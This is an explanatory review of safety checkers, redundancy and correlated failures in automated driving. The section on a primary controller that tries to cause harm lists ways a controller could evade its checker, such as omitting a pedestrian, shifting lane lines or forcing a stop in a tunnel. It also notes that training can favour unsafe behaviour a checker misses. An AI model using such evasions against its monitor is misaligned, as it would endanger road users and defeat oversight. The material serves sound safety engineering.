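A trajectory check cannot help if it relies on the faulty data. In *Silent Failures in Physical AI*, Or (2026) uses the term "silent failure" for cases where a system acts confidently on a wrong picture of the world while everything seems to work. In one of Or's examples, a warehouse robot moving at 1.2 metres per second needs 0.95 metres to stop, including its reaction time and a safety margin. If a hidden pallet leaves only 0.8 metres reliably clear, the robot should not proceed. But if an outdated map shows an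 empty aisle, a correct stopping-distance check approves the move. Or, who runs the company STATE16, proposes a separate test of whether the picture of the scene is reliable enough to act on.

### Missed objects, wrong predictions and unsafe plans

Some perception errors matter much more than others. Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026), in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, simulated a car crossing a one-way street while five cars with right of way approached. The control software looked for a gap in the traffic. In 9,661 of the 18,356 runs, the researchers altered the picture of the scene that perception passed to this software.

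About 1% of the unaltered runs ended in a collision. Failing to detect one of the approaching cars multiplied the odds of a collision by 5.2, and a blind region 40 to 60 degrees wide multiplied them by 4.9. An angular error of 5 to 25 degrees multiplied them by 2.5, a phantom car by 2.2, and a delay of about 0.3 or 0.6 seconds by 1.8. Errors in the distance to the other cars had no clear effect on collisions in this scenario, but they reduced the clearance between cars.

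These figures probably understate the effect of a lasting error. In half of the altered conditions, each run had a chance of between 1% and 50% of containing the error, so many of those runs had none. The ranking also comes from one intersection and a simple control program, and might differ on a motorway.

Missing an object was the most dangerous error, and a trajectory check that uses the same object list cannot correct it. Independent sensors may detect the object, and a second perception program that uses the same data may also detect it if the object is visible in that data. In *Connected Dependability Cage*, a monitor compares several perception models and excludes those inconsistent with the rest. This works well when one model makes a mistake the others don't. But if only one model detects a pedestrian, excluding that model could discard a correct detection.

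The geometric lidar detector can also trigger braking for a misclassified object, but it can't help when the right action depends on what the object is.

Deliberate deception of sensors can also produce false, missing or misplaced objects, much as ordinary faults do.

A reachable-set check would protect against the wrong prediction in Fu and colleagues' T-junction case, as long as the pedestrian stayed within the check's assumed limits on movement. A second sensor would miss the error because it would only confirm where the pedestrian was standing.

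Trajectory checks are most useful when perception is correct and the plan is bad, as in Pek and Althoff's test with the foam car. A monitor that flags unfamiliar inputs can miss these failures, because a bad plan can arise on an ordinary street.

### Safe driving that breaks the law

Waymo's school-bus recall involved no collisions. On 22 September 2025, a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. By mid-November, Waymo knew of 12 citations for similar incidents. According to the filing with NHTSA, the sensors that detect people and help the car avoid collisions worked normally throughout. A checker that tested only for collisions could have accepted all of these trajectories.

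The missing rule, that a car must not pass a school bus while its red lights are flashing or its stop arm is out, is easy to write. It is harder to give the checker the facts it needs to apply the rule. A simple lidar detector can't detect whether a light is flashing, so the checker needs camera perception, probably learned. It also needs to include which rule takes priority. Waymo's software had a reasonable feature for keeping out of the way of priority vehicles, and the remedy stopped that feature from overriding the duty to wait.

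A person acting as the second channel can also be wrong. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US accident investigator, describes an incident in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. A Waymo car correctly stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistance agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", which led the car to pass the bus illegally while the stop arms were still out.

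In November 2026, the regulator began examining whether the recall remedy had worked, because most of the violations had happened after Waymo finished installing it. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) also reports Waymo's response that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

### The wrong place

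A car can drive safely and lawfully to the wrong address, or enter a closed road without coming near another vehicle. Albeu's Albanian-language report *SHBA-ja heton Waymo-n pasi robotaksitë dyshohet se nuk ndalojnë pranë autobusëve shkollorë* (2026) mentions a Waymo recall in June 2026 over software that let cars enter closed roadworks. It adds that California barred Waymo from its freeways in November, after cars had entered closed sections.

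In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) tested whether driving-safety checks detect errors in a car's high-level commands. In their simulation, the car had to pass required checkpoints, avoid restricted zones and reach its goal before its fuel budget ran out. They altered the commands so that the car skipped or delayed a checkpoint, approached or entered a restricted zone, or wasted too much fuel. They ran each method 108 times, with different traffic and checkpoint layouts.

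| Check | Missions completed | Mission faults detected | Restricted-zone violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 0% | 31% |
| Simplex-style driving-safety check | 44% | 0% | 31% |
| Collision-avoidance algorithm (ORCA) | 40% | 0% | 41% |
| Driving safety, looking ahead | 48% | 0% | 31% |
| Mission rules, present state only | 44% | 41% | 29% |
| Driving safety and mission, looking ahead | 73% | 59% | 15% |

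The margins of error are 7 to 9 percentage points, so the first five methods completed about the same share of missions. The driving-safety checks detected none of the mission faults because they were designed without information about checkpoints, zones or fuel. The study doesn't show how often real cars receive commands with these faults.

The last two rows offer the more informative comparison. A monitor that checked only the mission's present state detected many faults, but often too late to save the mission. The most successful method predicted where each command would lead and rejected those that would make the mission impossible. It completed 52% of missions when it looked one step ahead and 72% when it looked four steps ahead. At four steps, it also rejected 8% of feasible commands in runs without faults.

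Tsai and Hariri repeated the test with a learned controller, using 36 runs per method. The controller completed 28% of missions on its own, 25% with a driving-safety check and 75% with the mission check.

Detecting a problem did not always prevent a failure. In all 30 failed runs that the researchers analysed for the full method, the fallback had taken over but the mission still failed. The fallback could only keep to its lane and slow down. Twenty-four of those runs included a driving-safety failure.

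The mission check also depended on having the correct mission to compare against. If a booking error gives the wrong Station Road as the destination, the primary controller and the checker will both accept the route. Only a separate confirmation from the passenger or dispatcher would reveal the mistake.

### Failed brakes and steering

A checker controls which command reaches the brakes, so it can't help if the brakes don't respond. Comparing the commanded braking with the car's actual deceleration reveals the failure, but the car still needs another way to stop, such as a second brake circuit.

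The baseline policy in *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) lets a car continue in a reduced mode after losing a sensor, a computer or one power path, but allows only a minimal-risk manoeuvre after a steering or braking actuator fails.

The checker also needs information about any loss of vehicle performance. A car that can brake at 8 m/s² stops from 20 m/s in 25 metres. If one brake circuit fails and halves its braking, it needs 50 metres. A trajectory check still based on full braking will accept gaps that are far too short.

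The switch to the fallback can fail even when the actuators work. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review, notes that the logic for handing control between redundant systems has its own failure modes, and that research on algorithms tends to neglect them.

### If the primary controller tried to cause harm

Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has proposed a thought experiment for finding failures that a checker would miss. Suppose the primary controller tried to cause as much harm as possible and knew every detail of the design. If it could succeed despite the checker, safety depends on the primary controller too, and engineers must either build it to a suitably high safety standard or have strong evidence that it will not fail in that way.

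Several of the designs in earlier sections fail this test:

- If the checker uses the primary controller's list of objects, the controller can leave out a pedestrian.
- In Synergistic Redundancy, the controller can report an obstacle and drive into it anyway.
- In Synergistic Simplex, the controller can move the lane lines so that an obstacle in the car's own lane appears to be two lanes away, where the checker ignores it.
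- In certified control, the controller can leave out the laser readings from a motorcycle 96 metres ahead. At 70 mph, the car may be too close to stop by the time the gap in the readings becomes large enough to fail the check.

Even if these gaps were fixed, collision checks would not cover some harmful actions. The controller could brake hard in front of a lorry following too closely, or stop on a railway crossing. It could even use the checker to cause harm by proposing an unsafe trajectory in a tunnel so that the fallback stops the car there.

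A design also fails if the primary controller can override the checker, because a faulty controller could then get any dangerous command past it. Engineers may want to allow overrides because simple checkers tend to be overcautious and might, for example, keep a car out of an alley only slightly wider than the car. Koopman proposes accepting the lost convenience or building a better checker instead.

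Pek and Althoff's malicious planner was a milder test, because it did not look for weaknesses in the checker.

Koopman's question is too strict to use as a pass/fail test. A learned controller isn't trying to cause harm, so its occasional mistakes won't usually combine in the worst possible way, and a checker with known gaps may still prevent most accidents. If harm included stopping in a bad place, almost any useful car would fail.

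Asking which failures each channel catches is most useful for listing the cases that the checker doesn't cover and the primary controller must handle alone. Engineers can make this list without predicting how a neural network will fail, which they can't do reliably, and the list stays valid after retraining if the checker and its inputs stay the same. They then need separate evidence that the primary controller handles each case. For example, they need to show that it almost never misses a motorcycle at 96 metres.

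Even a controller that isn't designed to evade the checker can make mistakes that the checker misses. If engineers train the controller with the checker running, training may favour whatever the checker accepts, including unsafe behaviour that it fails to detect. The same objects can also be difficult for both systems. A distant motorcycle reflects few laser pulses, so the primary controller is more likely to miss it at the distance where the checker's test is too coarse to catch the error.

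## Do the two systems fail independently?

Suppose the primary controller misses 1 hazard in 1,000, and the checker, tested alone, also misses 1 in 1,000. If their failures are independent, meaning that one failing doesn't change the chance that the other fails, both miss 1 hazard in a million. If the checker misses exactly the hazards that the primary controller misses, both miss 1 in 1,000 and the checker prevents nothing. How much the checker adds therefore depends on how often the two fail together, which can't be determined from their separate failure rates.

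### A backup with the same software

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course about 37 seconds into its flight sequence, broke up and exploded. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to the two inertial units that measured the rocket's orientation and movement. The units had identical hardware and software, and one was active while the other was ready to take over immediately.

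A routine that aligned the units before launch kept running after lift-off. On Ariane 4, this avoided repeating an alignment of 45 minutes or more if the countdown stopped in its last seconds. Ariane 5 had no use for the feature, but engineers kept it because the software had worked well. During the flight, the routine tried to convert a value related to horizontal movement into an integer format too small to hold it. The specification required a unit's computer to shut down after any such error. Both units were running the same code on the same flight, so both shut down at almost the same time.

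Engineers had identified seven variables that could cause this kind of error. They protected four but left the other three, including this one, unprotected because they believed those three were physically limited or had a large safety margin. Nobody had tested the units on Ariane 5's trajectory.

The board blames a culture of preparing only for random hardware failures. Shutting down a broken computer and switching to its twin suits such failures, but here the rule shut down two healthy computers that could have kept supplying their best estimates. The European Space Agency's *Ariane 501 Presentation of Inquiry Board report* (1996) lists the corrections, including turning off the alignment routine after lift-off and no longer shutting down the processor when it detects a fault.

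### Twenty-seven programs for one task

One possible remedy is to have a different team write the backup's software. In N-version programming, several teams write programs from the same specification, and a voter picks the majority output. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether such programs fail independently.

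Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether a simple anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that testing would not remove the same mistakes from all of them. The researchers then ran every program on the same million inputs and compared its results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

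The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and 23 were correct on more than 99.9% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post, estimates that independent failures would have produced about 127. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. The common faults involved programs from both universities, so shared teaching is an unlikely explanation.

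Some programmers made the same mistake in geometry. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and these programmers forgot one of the two cases. One of their programs failed 231 times and another failed 37 times, and the first failed on every input that the second failed on.

The result started a long dispute. Algirdas Avizienis, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that the experiment used casual classroom methods and too little testing, and that its problem was too small to allow much diversity. They also reported that identical faults were rare in their own work.

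Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that counting identical faults does not test independence, because programs with different faults, sometimes in unrelated parts of the code, had still failed on the same inputs. They also cited a NASA-led experiment with 20 programs, developed with methods close to those the critics recommended. A group that included one of the critics analysed the results and also rejected independence. This answers the complaint about methods fairly well, although the programs in both experiments were small and written by students.

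In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. They tried 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 tests. The table compares the two experiments, including the results when three programs vote. The last row follows from the individual failure rates.

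| Per million inputs | 27 student programs | 48 AI-written programs |
|---|---|---|
| Two or more programs failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Expected if failures were independent | 127 | 115 |
| Average failures of one program | about 700 | 387 |
| Average failures of a group of three | about 40 | 131 |
| Expected for a group of three if independent | about 1 | about 0.3 |

Voting helped in both experiments, but far less than it would have if the failures had been independent. With the AI-written programs, much of the gain came from outvoting one poor program that failed 10,469 times. The other 47 averaged about 173 failures each.

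The most common mistake among the AI-written programs was again geometric. To test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger than the smallest circle that contains them. Using different agents or languages did not prevent this mistake. Ron and colleagues found 158 pairs of programs from different agents in which both programs failed on some inputs. In 87 of these pairs, the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs. If engineers use coding agents to write both a primary controller and its checker, the two could also fail on the same inputs.

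### Why separate teams fail together

Eckhardt and Lee published a mathematical explanation in 1985, based on the idea that some situations are harder than others. Littlewood and Miller later extended it to teams that use different methods. Let d_A(x) be the probability that channel A fails in situation x, and d_B(x) the same for channel B. Even if the two channels fail independently within each situation, the overall probability that both fail is

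P(both fail) = p_A·p_B + Cov(d_A, d_B)

Here p_A and p_B are the channels' average failure probabilities. The covariance, Cov, is positive if situations that are hard for A tend to be hard for B. If both teams use the same method, d_A and d_B are the same function, and the covariance becomes the variance of the difficulty, which can't be negative. Separate teams using the same method can therefore expect independent failures only if every situation is equally hard.

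For example, suppose 1% of situations are hard. Each channel fails in 1% of the hard situations and never in the others, so each fails once in 10,000 situations overall. Multiplying these rates gives a joint failure once in 100 million. But both channels face the same hard situations, so the correct probability is

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1 in a million

The rate at which both systems fail together is a hundred times the product of their separate failure rates. The primary controller fails only in hard situations, where the checker's chance of failing is 1 in 100 instead of its overall 1 in 10,000.

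Different methods can reduce the overlap. The next table keeps the same failure rates but gives each channel its own set of hard situations.

| Share of A's hard situations that are also hard for B | Both fail |
|---|---|
| All | 1 in 1 million |
| Half | 1 in 2 million |
| 1%, the overlap expected by chance | 1 in 100 million |
| None | never |

In the last row, the covariance is negative, so the two systems fail together less often than they would if they were independent. This is the best argument for pairing a camera with a radar instead of another camera. But removing half of the overlap only halves the joint failures, leaving them 50 times as frequent as multiplying the two failure rates would predict.

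A few shared failures have a large effect on designs with three channels too. If each channel fails once in 1,000 decisions and the failures are independent, a majority vote fails about 3 times in a million, as does the primary-guardian-fallback rule. Now suppose that 5% of each channel's failures come from causes that affect all three. These causes alone add

0.05 × 0.001 = 5 in 100,000

or 50 in a million, which swamps the original 3. Making every channel ten times as reliable would cut the independent part to a hundredth but the shared part only to a tenth. To keep the shared part down to 3 in a million at the original failure rate, no more than 0.3% of each channel's failures could be shared.

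Bansal and colleagues avoid this calculation for Synergistic Simplex by assuming that the checker never fails under the conditions for which it has been verified. Outside those conditions, the two systems could still fail together, for example when an object is too small or too distant to fall within a lidar detector's guaranteed range.

### What learned channels share

Two learned channels can have the same weaknesses even if their networks have different designs. If both train on the same recorded drives, both may lack examples of overturned trailers. If labelers don't mark cables hanging over the road, both networks can learn to ignore the cables. A simulator with unrealistic rain could make both channels look safer than they are. Developers who move between the two projects may also bring the same assumptions to each.

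The channels can also share equipment. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) gives two reasons to doubt that a monitor is independent: both systems may rely on GPS, and their sensors may struggle in similar situations. Possenti and colleagues add that software which merges sensor data is often built on the implicit assumption that sensors deteriorate independently. This assumption holds reasonably well when sunlight blinds a camera but not the radar, and less well for calibration and timing faults.

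*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) reports preliminary evidence that vision networks' errors can't be assumed independent, even when the networks use different sources of data. It does not compare cameras with lidar or radar. It suggests training networks to make their failures less correlated.

More recently, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen wrong answers at random. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar errors. More accurate models also agreed more often when they were wrong, even if they came from different companies and had different architectures.

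This measure covers only cases where both models are wrong, and gives how often they make the same mistake, so it can't be used to tell how often both are wrong. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. Correlations between pairs of models ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Human forecasters' errors typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3.

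Correlated errors can make a vote worse than a single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Checking for disagreement could therefore have flagged many of the majority's mistakes, but it would also have flagged many correct answers and would not have shown which model to trust.

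Kim and colleagues also tested an arrangement much like a learned checker, in which one model graded the others' answers. The grader overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too. It underrated more accurate models, because it rejected right answers to questions that it got wrong. A checker on a car that made these errors would miss hazards and raise false alarms.

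The numbers can't be applied to driving. The language models all received the same text, while a camera network and a lidar network receive different physical measurements, so their errors may overlap much less. The results still show that a different supplier or network design is not enough evidence of independence.

### How BMW models shared causes

Carmakers can try to identify shared causes of failure and include them in the risk calculation. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes how BMW did this for a system that drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. The paper's numerical examples are simplified and partly invented.

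In one example, a car brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of its three sensors detect the danger. In 1,000 test encounters, the sensors miss the pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times. To allow for the small sample, Werling and colleagues add one to each count of misses and two to the number of encounters. The estimated failure probabilities are then 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. If the sensors fail independently, the vote fails with a probability of

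p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 1.1 in 100,000

Testing the complete system directly would take about 100,000 failure-free encounters to support the same estimate, so the calculation reduces the testing by a factor of 100.

But the three totals don't show whether the misses happened together. If the second sensor's only miss occurred in the same encounter as one of the third sensor's, the vote failed once in those 1,000 encounters, which is about 90 times the calculated rate. One event is too few for a reliable estimate, but it would be a good reason to doubt that the sensors fail independently.

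Werling and colleagues give a realistic cause of overlapping failures. Radar and lidar software can both struggle to separate a stationary object from the background, so both are more likely to miss a stopped car than a moving one. Rain can shorten detection distances and make the road slippery, so the car detects an obstacle late just when it needs more room to stop.

BMW reduces the overlap by using different kinds of sensor and training their networks on separate data sets. Engineers then model what remains, one dangerous scenario at a time. For a stopped car that partly blocks the lane, the process is roughly as follows:

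- On a test track, they vary factors such as the car's speed, the position and angle of the stopped vehicle, and the rain. They measure how each factor changes the distance at which each sensor detects the vehicle.
- They keep even a weak factor in the model if it affects several sensors, because a small effect on all of them at once can matter more than a large effect on one.
- They build a Bayesian network, a diagram that shows which quantities affect which others, with a probability distribution for each.
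- They simulate many random cases. The same speed and weather apply to all three sensors in each case, so a bad combination can make all of them detect the vehicle late.

This applies Eckhardt and Lee's idea. The engineers treat failures as independent only after accounting for the conditions the sensors share, then average over those conditions.

In the worked example, the risk estimated from 100,000 simulated cases was about ten times the budget for the whole system. Speed was the main cause, because at higher speeds all three sensors detected the stopped vehicle later and the car needed more room to brake. The solution was to limit how much faster the car could drive than traffic in the next lane, which reduced the danger for all three channels.

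The model can include only causes that engineers have thought to test. Werling and colleagues also acknowledge that failures are so rare that it is hard to estimate how strongly they depend on one another. Their framework is much better than multiplying the overall failure rates, but their examples do not show how often the sensors in BMW's cars fail together.

### Can engineers multiply the failure rates?

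Mobileye multiplies the miss rates of two subsystems, one using cameras and the other using radar and lidar. Their misses should seldom overlap, because the sensors have different weaknesses and Mobileye develops the subsystems separately. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* gives the examples of mud on a camera lens and large metal plates on the road that confuse a radar. Neither problem should affect the other sensor.

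Mobileye's *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) quotes the company's chief executive, Amnon Shashua, who compares the design to carrying an iPhone and an Android phone and asking how likely both are to crash at once. The comparison works for software bugs, but separate software doesn't protect against a cause that would disable both phones, such as their owner falling into a river.

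Suppose each subsystem dangerously misses an object once in 10,000 hours. Multiplying the hourly probabilities gives a joint miss once in 100 million hours. About 30,000 hours of driving without a miss would be enough to show, with 95% confidence, that one subsystem meets its target of one miss in 10,000 hours. But if both subsystems ran in the same cars for those 30,000 hours and never failed together, the data would show only that joint misses happen less than once in 10,000 hours. The rest of the claimed safety, a factor of 10,000, would come from assuming independence.

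Butler and Finelli of NASA raised this objection to separately written programs in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They argued that experiments can't establish independence at extremely low failure rates, and that the other arguments for it are too weak to justify assuming it. Fully testing whether a controller and its checker fail independently would take as much driving as testing the pair directly, and multiplying their failure rates was meant to avoid that driving.

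Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues allow for some dependence with the factor c in their bound, 3cp², though they also state that some pairs of sensors have completely uncorrelated errors. In the earlier example, where 1% of situations were hard for both channels, c was 100. But c may rise as the channels improve. If developers fix most of the hard cases, so that only 1 situation in 10,000 is still hard, and each channel still fails in 1% of those, c becomes 10,000. Each channel then fails 100 times less often, but joint failures also become only 100 times rarer, instead of the 10,000 times they would if c had stayed at 100.

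The calculation also leaves out the parts that the two subsystems share after perception. Mobileye filters both pictures of the road through the same RSS rules, so if those rules set too low a limit on how hard the car in front can brake, both subsystems can accept the same unsafe gap. Mobileye reasonably treats driving decisions as a separate problem, but this means the product of the two perception failure rates is not the failure rate of the whole car.

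Running both subsystems on the same roads at the same time would give the most useful evidence. Mobileye's separate development fleets can measure each subsystem's failure rate but not how often both would have missed the same object. Mobileye's account of its methodology gives no figure for these shared misses.

Engineers could collect the camera subsystem's dangerous misses and count how many the other subsystem shared. At one miss in 10,000 hours, collecting 300 would take about 3 million hours. If none were shared, the engineers could conclude with 95% confidence that the second subsystem shares fewer than 1% of the first one's misses, and so that joint misses happen less than about once in a million hours. This would be strong evidence for the second subsystem, but that limit is still a hundred times higher than the rate obtained by multiplying the two miss rates. Even three shared misses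 among the 300 would be about a hundred times what independence predicts, and would be a good reason not to multiply the rates.

Tests in difficult conditions could find shared failures sooner. Engineers could place stationary and unusual objects on a track in fog, heavy rain and low sun, and record how far away each subsystem detects them. If both detect the same objects late, their failures are probably not independent. The results would also show in which conditions the car should slow down or stop driving itself, whether or not the two failure rates can be multiplied.

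## How much does checking help, and what do false alarms cost?

Several research groups tested checkers around driving models in simulation in 2026. The most informative tests compare three versions of the same car: the primary controller alone, the controller with a checker that can only brake, and the controller with a checker and a capable fallback planner. Without the second version, readers can't tell whether a gain came from the check or from a better planner.

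### One check, two planners

*Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) combines a rule-based planner, PDM-Closed, with a mostly learned one, FlowDrive. Each planner proposes a trajectory at every step. A verifier projects all other road users forward at their present speed and direction, and rejects a trajectory if the car would cause a collision within 2 seconds. The system then uses a scoring formula to choose between the trajectories that pass. If neither passes, the car brakes in a straight line at 8 m/s².

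They tested this on 1,118 scenes from recorded traffic in the nuPlan simulator, with simulated drivers who respond to the car.

| Version | Collisions the car caused | Scenes scored zero | Overall score (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed as published | 25 | 35 | 92.2 |
| FlowDrive as published | 25 | 32 | 93.0 |
| Both planners, no verifier | 40 | 38 | 92.8 |
| PDM-Closed with the verifier | 17 | 28 | 92.4 |
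| FlowDrive with the verifier | 15 | 23 | 93.4 |
| Both planners with the verifier | 16 | 17 | 94.2 |

With their built-in safety checks on, the two planners caused 25 collisions each. The new verifier cut that to 16, roughly a third fewer. The drop from 40 to 16 is a weaker comparison, because the researchers had switched off both planners' built-in checks to get the 40. Harder braking may explain part of the verifier's gain over the built-in checks, which worked only below 5 m/s and braked at about 4 m/s². The verifier works at every speed and brakes twice as hard.

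Adding the second planner did not reduce collisions further, but it did reduce failed scenes and emergency stops. At least one planner's trajectory failed the check in 0.70% of time steps, and both failed in 0.12%. So in about five out of six of those steps, the car could follow the other planner's trajectory instead of stopping.

Le Large and colleagues examined the 16 remaining collisions. No planner could have avoided ten of them, in some cases because the scene began with the car about to crash. In two others, the other vehicle was at fault. Only four came from the verifier's simple predictions or from noisy object data, so the check did nearly as well as it could on this benchmark. But the planners and the verifier all used the simulator's list of objects, so the test provides little evidence of how well the check works when perception misses a pedestrian.

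### What the car does after a rejection

*AutoAgent0* shows more clearly what a check achieves without a good fallback. The researchers added the system's parts one at a time to SparseDriveV2, a learned driving model, and tested each version on Fail2Drive, a set of simulated routes with unusual events.

| Version | Successful routes | Collisions per route |
|---|---|---|
| Driving model alone | 63.4% | 0.445 |
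| With a rule-based check and braking | 60.0% | 0.095 |
| With better scene information for the check | 74.0% | 0.050 |
| With recovery manoeuvres as well | 83.4% | 0.145 |
| Full system with perfect scene information | 90.3% | 0.110 |

The check alone prevented nearly four-fifths of the collisions, but slightly fewer routes succeeded, because braking does not get a car past an obstacle. Better scene information, which added missed objects and removed false ones, reduced collisions and increased route success. Recovery manoeuvres, such as reversing or driving round a blockage, let more cars finish but almost tripled the collisions, since moving past a blockage is riskier than waiting behind it. When the system picked manoeuvres at random, collisions rose to 0.210 per route and the success rate fell to 73.0%.

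Other checks also reduced the success rate when they left the vehicle no good way to continue. On 160 of the routes, the model alone succeeded 63.8% of the time. Braking according to the RSS rules lowered this to 55.6%, and slowing down whenever the model's output seemed uncertain lowered it to 46.3%.

The full system has an unrealistic advantage in the simulator, which pauses while a language model selects a recovery manoeuvre. This typically takes about 4.2 seconds, during which a real car moving at 10 m/s would travel 42 metres.

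In *ROSE-Drive*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found an even larger difference between the check and the rest of the system. Their design uses a vision-language model, which interprets images and text together, to identify tasks such as merging or passing an obstacle. Purpose-built programs called skills then help carry out these tasks. A skill may control the speed while the driving model continues to steer, and a safety filter checks the combined command.

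The driving model alone succeeded on 39 of 62 simulated routes. It succeeded on 41 with the safety filter and extra perception, and on 60 with the full system. The filter therefore accounted for only two of the 21 additional successes. With the filter alone, the car still had 17 collisions with other vehicles, compared with none for the full system.

The results also depended on how the system took control and returned it. When a skill took over the whole car instead of sharing control, only 41 routes succeeded, partly because a weak rule-based planner then had to supply any missing path or speed. When the system returned control without checking that the model was ready, 55 routes succeeded and the car had four collisions with other vehicles. In one merge, the car had joined the traffic at 10.9 m/s, above the model's limit of 9.7 m/s, and the model was commanding full braking. The full system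 kept control for another 0.4 seconds, until its handover checks passed.

The results on these 62 routes overstate the average benefit, since Huang and colleagues chose 18 of them because the model performed poorly on them. On the other 44, the filter left the number of successes unchanged at 32, while the full system raised it to 42. The researchers had also developed the skills on some routes from the same benchmark. On that benchmark's held-out routes, the success rate was 93.5% with or without the full system. But on unused routes from two harder sets, the full system raised it from 73% to 95% and from 69% to 95%, so the improvement was not limited to the development routes.

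### A fallback that adds crashes

Janssen, Braat and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World*, tested a system that switches from a learned planner to an optimising one. A checker calculates a risk value for each point on the learned planner's path. The value is high near other road users, off the road, in lanes the car should not use and at intersections where it must give way. If any value exceeds a threshold, the second planner takes over and searches for the path with the least risk over the next 3 seconds.

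In each of 160 simulated runs, a car or an ambulance drove through a red light towards the automated car. The researchers varied its speed, the intersection and the distance at which the event began.

| Runs with | Learned planner alone | With checker and second planner | Newer learned planner alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision with a vehicle | 48 | 5 | 8 |
| Collision with a tree or fence | 0 | 7 | 0 |

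Janssen and colleagues report that collisions with vehicles fell by 89%, but there were seven new collisions with objects beside the road. If no run had both kinds of collision, the total fell from 48 to 12, or by 75%. All seven new collisions happened at the intersection where the other vehicle came from the front. The second planner steered away from that vehicle, but its path required a sharper turn than the car could make, so the car left its lane and hit something beside the road. Checking whether the car could follow the second planner's path might have caught this.

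The newer learned planner did about as well without a checker, and the researchers did not test whether the checker would improve it. They also did not pair the checker with simple braking, so the results do not separate the effect of the check from that of the second planner.

The simulator made the checker's task easier by supplying the exact speeds of other vehicles, their lanes and whether they were emergency vehicles. The system also ran slower than real time, so its decisions would have come too late on a road.

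### Does the stated reason matter?

A check can improve driving even when it rejects paths for the wrong reasons. In *Seeing Is Not Steering*, Jain, Mahindrakar and colleagues (2026) tested for this with a learned planner that proposes 32 paths. A vision-language model listed facts about each scene, such as the colour of the traffic light, the distance to the stop line and the free distance ahead. A rule-based check removed any path that conflicted with these facts, such as one that crossed the stop line at a red light. The planner then chose from the remaining paths, or kept its original choice if none remained.

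The check raised the planner's score from 41.2 to 43.6 out of 100 on a set of difficult scenes. To measure how much of this gain came from the facts, the researchers built a control that switched to the planner's next-best path in the same scenes without consulting any facts. The fact check scored 2.0 points more than the control, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.1 to 4.2, so the facts may have contributed nothing. When the check used exact facts from maps and annotations, it beat a matching control by 3.6 points (interval 1.7 to 5.6).

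The check changed the path in 1,221 of 5,912 frames. The simulator confirmed that the rejected path had the stated problem in only 40% of those frames. Many of the other changes were probably false alarms. Further training made some of the facts more accurate, but the gain from the check fell from 2.4 points to 1.2.

The researchers also built a stronger planner and added a simpler check that limited how far the car could travel based on the stated free distance. The check barely changed the score on difficult scenes and lowered it from 90.2 to 88.2 on ordinary ones.

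The average combines two opposite effects. In the 344 ordinary-set scenes where the original planner made a serious error, such as a collision or running a red light, the limit raised the score by 3.7 points. In the remaining scenes, about 97% of the total, it lowered the score by 2.1 points because it shortened paths that were already safe. Facts taken from other scenes helped about as much in the 344 scenes, which suggests that the gain came from stopping earlier.

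A benchmark with many difficult scenes can therefore make a check look more useful than it would be on an ordinary trip. This benchmark also scored four-second paths instead of letting the car drive on, so it did not measure the later effects of an unnecessary stop.

### 36,000 checks an hour

A checker that tests ten commands a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If the chance of a false alarm is 1 in 100,000 per check, the car will have about one false alarm every three hours. To have only one false alarm every 1,000 hours, the chance per check would have to be 1 in 36 million.

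This is only a guide because false alarms cluster. Consecutive checks use nearly the same data, so a ghost object that lasts one second can cause ten false alarms in a row, which passengers would notice as a single braking event. If every false alarm came in a group of ten, the car would brake needlessly about once every 28 hours.

Existing checkers can have much higher false-alarm rates. On the worst of Pek and Althoff's recorded drives near Munich, their checker wrongly rejected a little under 1% of the human driver's inputs. At ten checks a second, that rate would produce about 300 false alarms an hour, although in their design a rejection does not make the car brake immediately.

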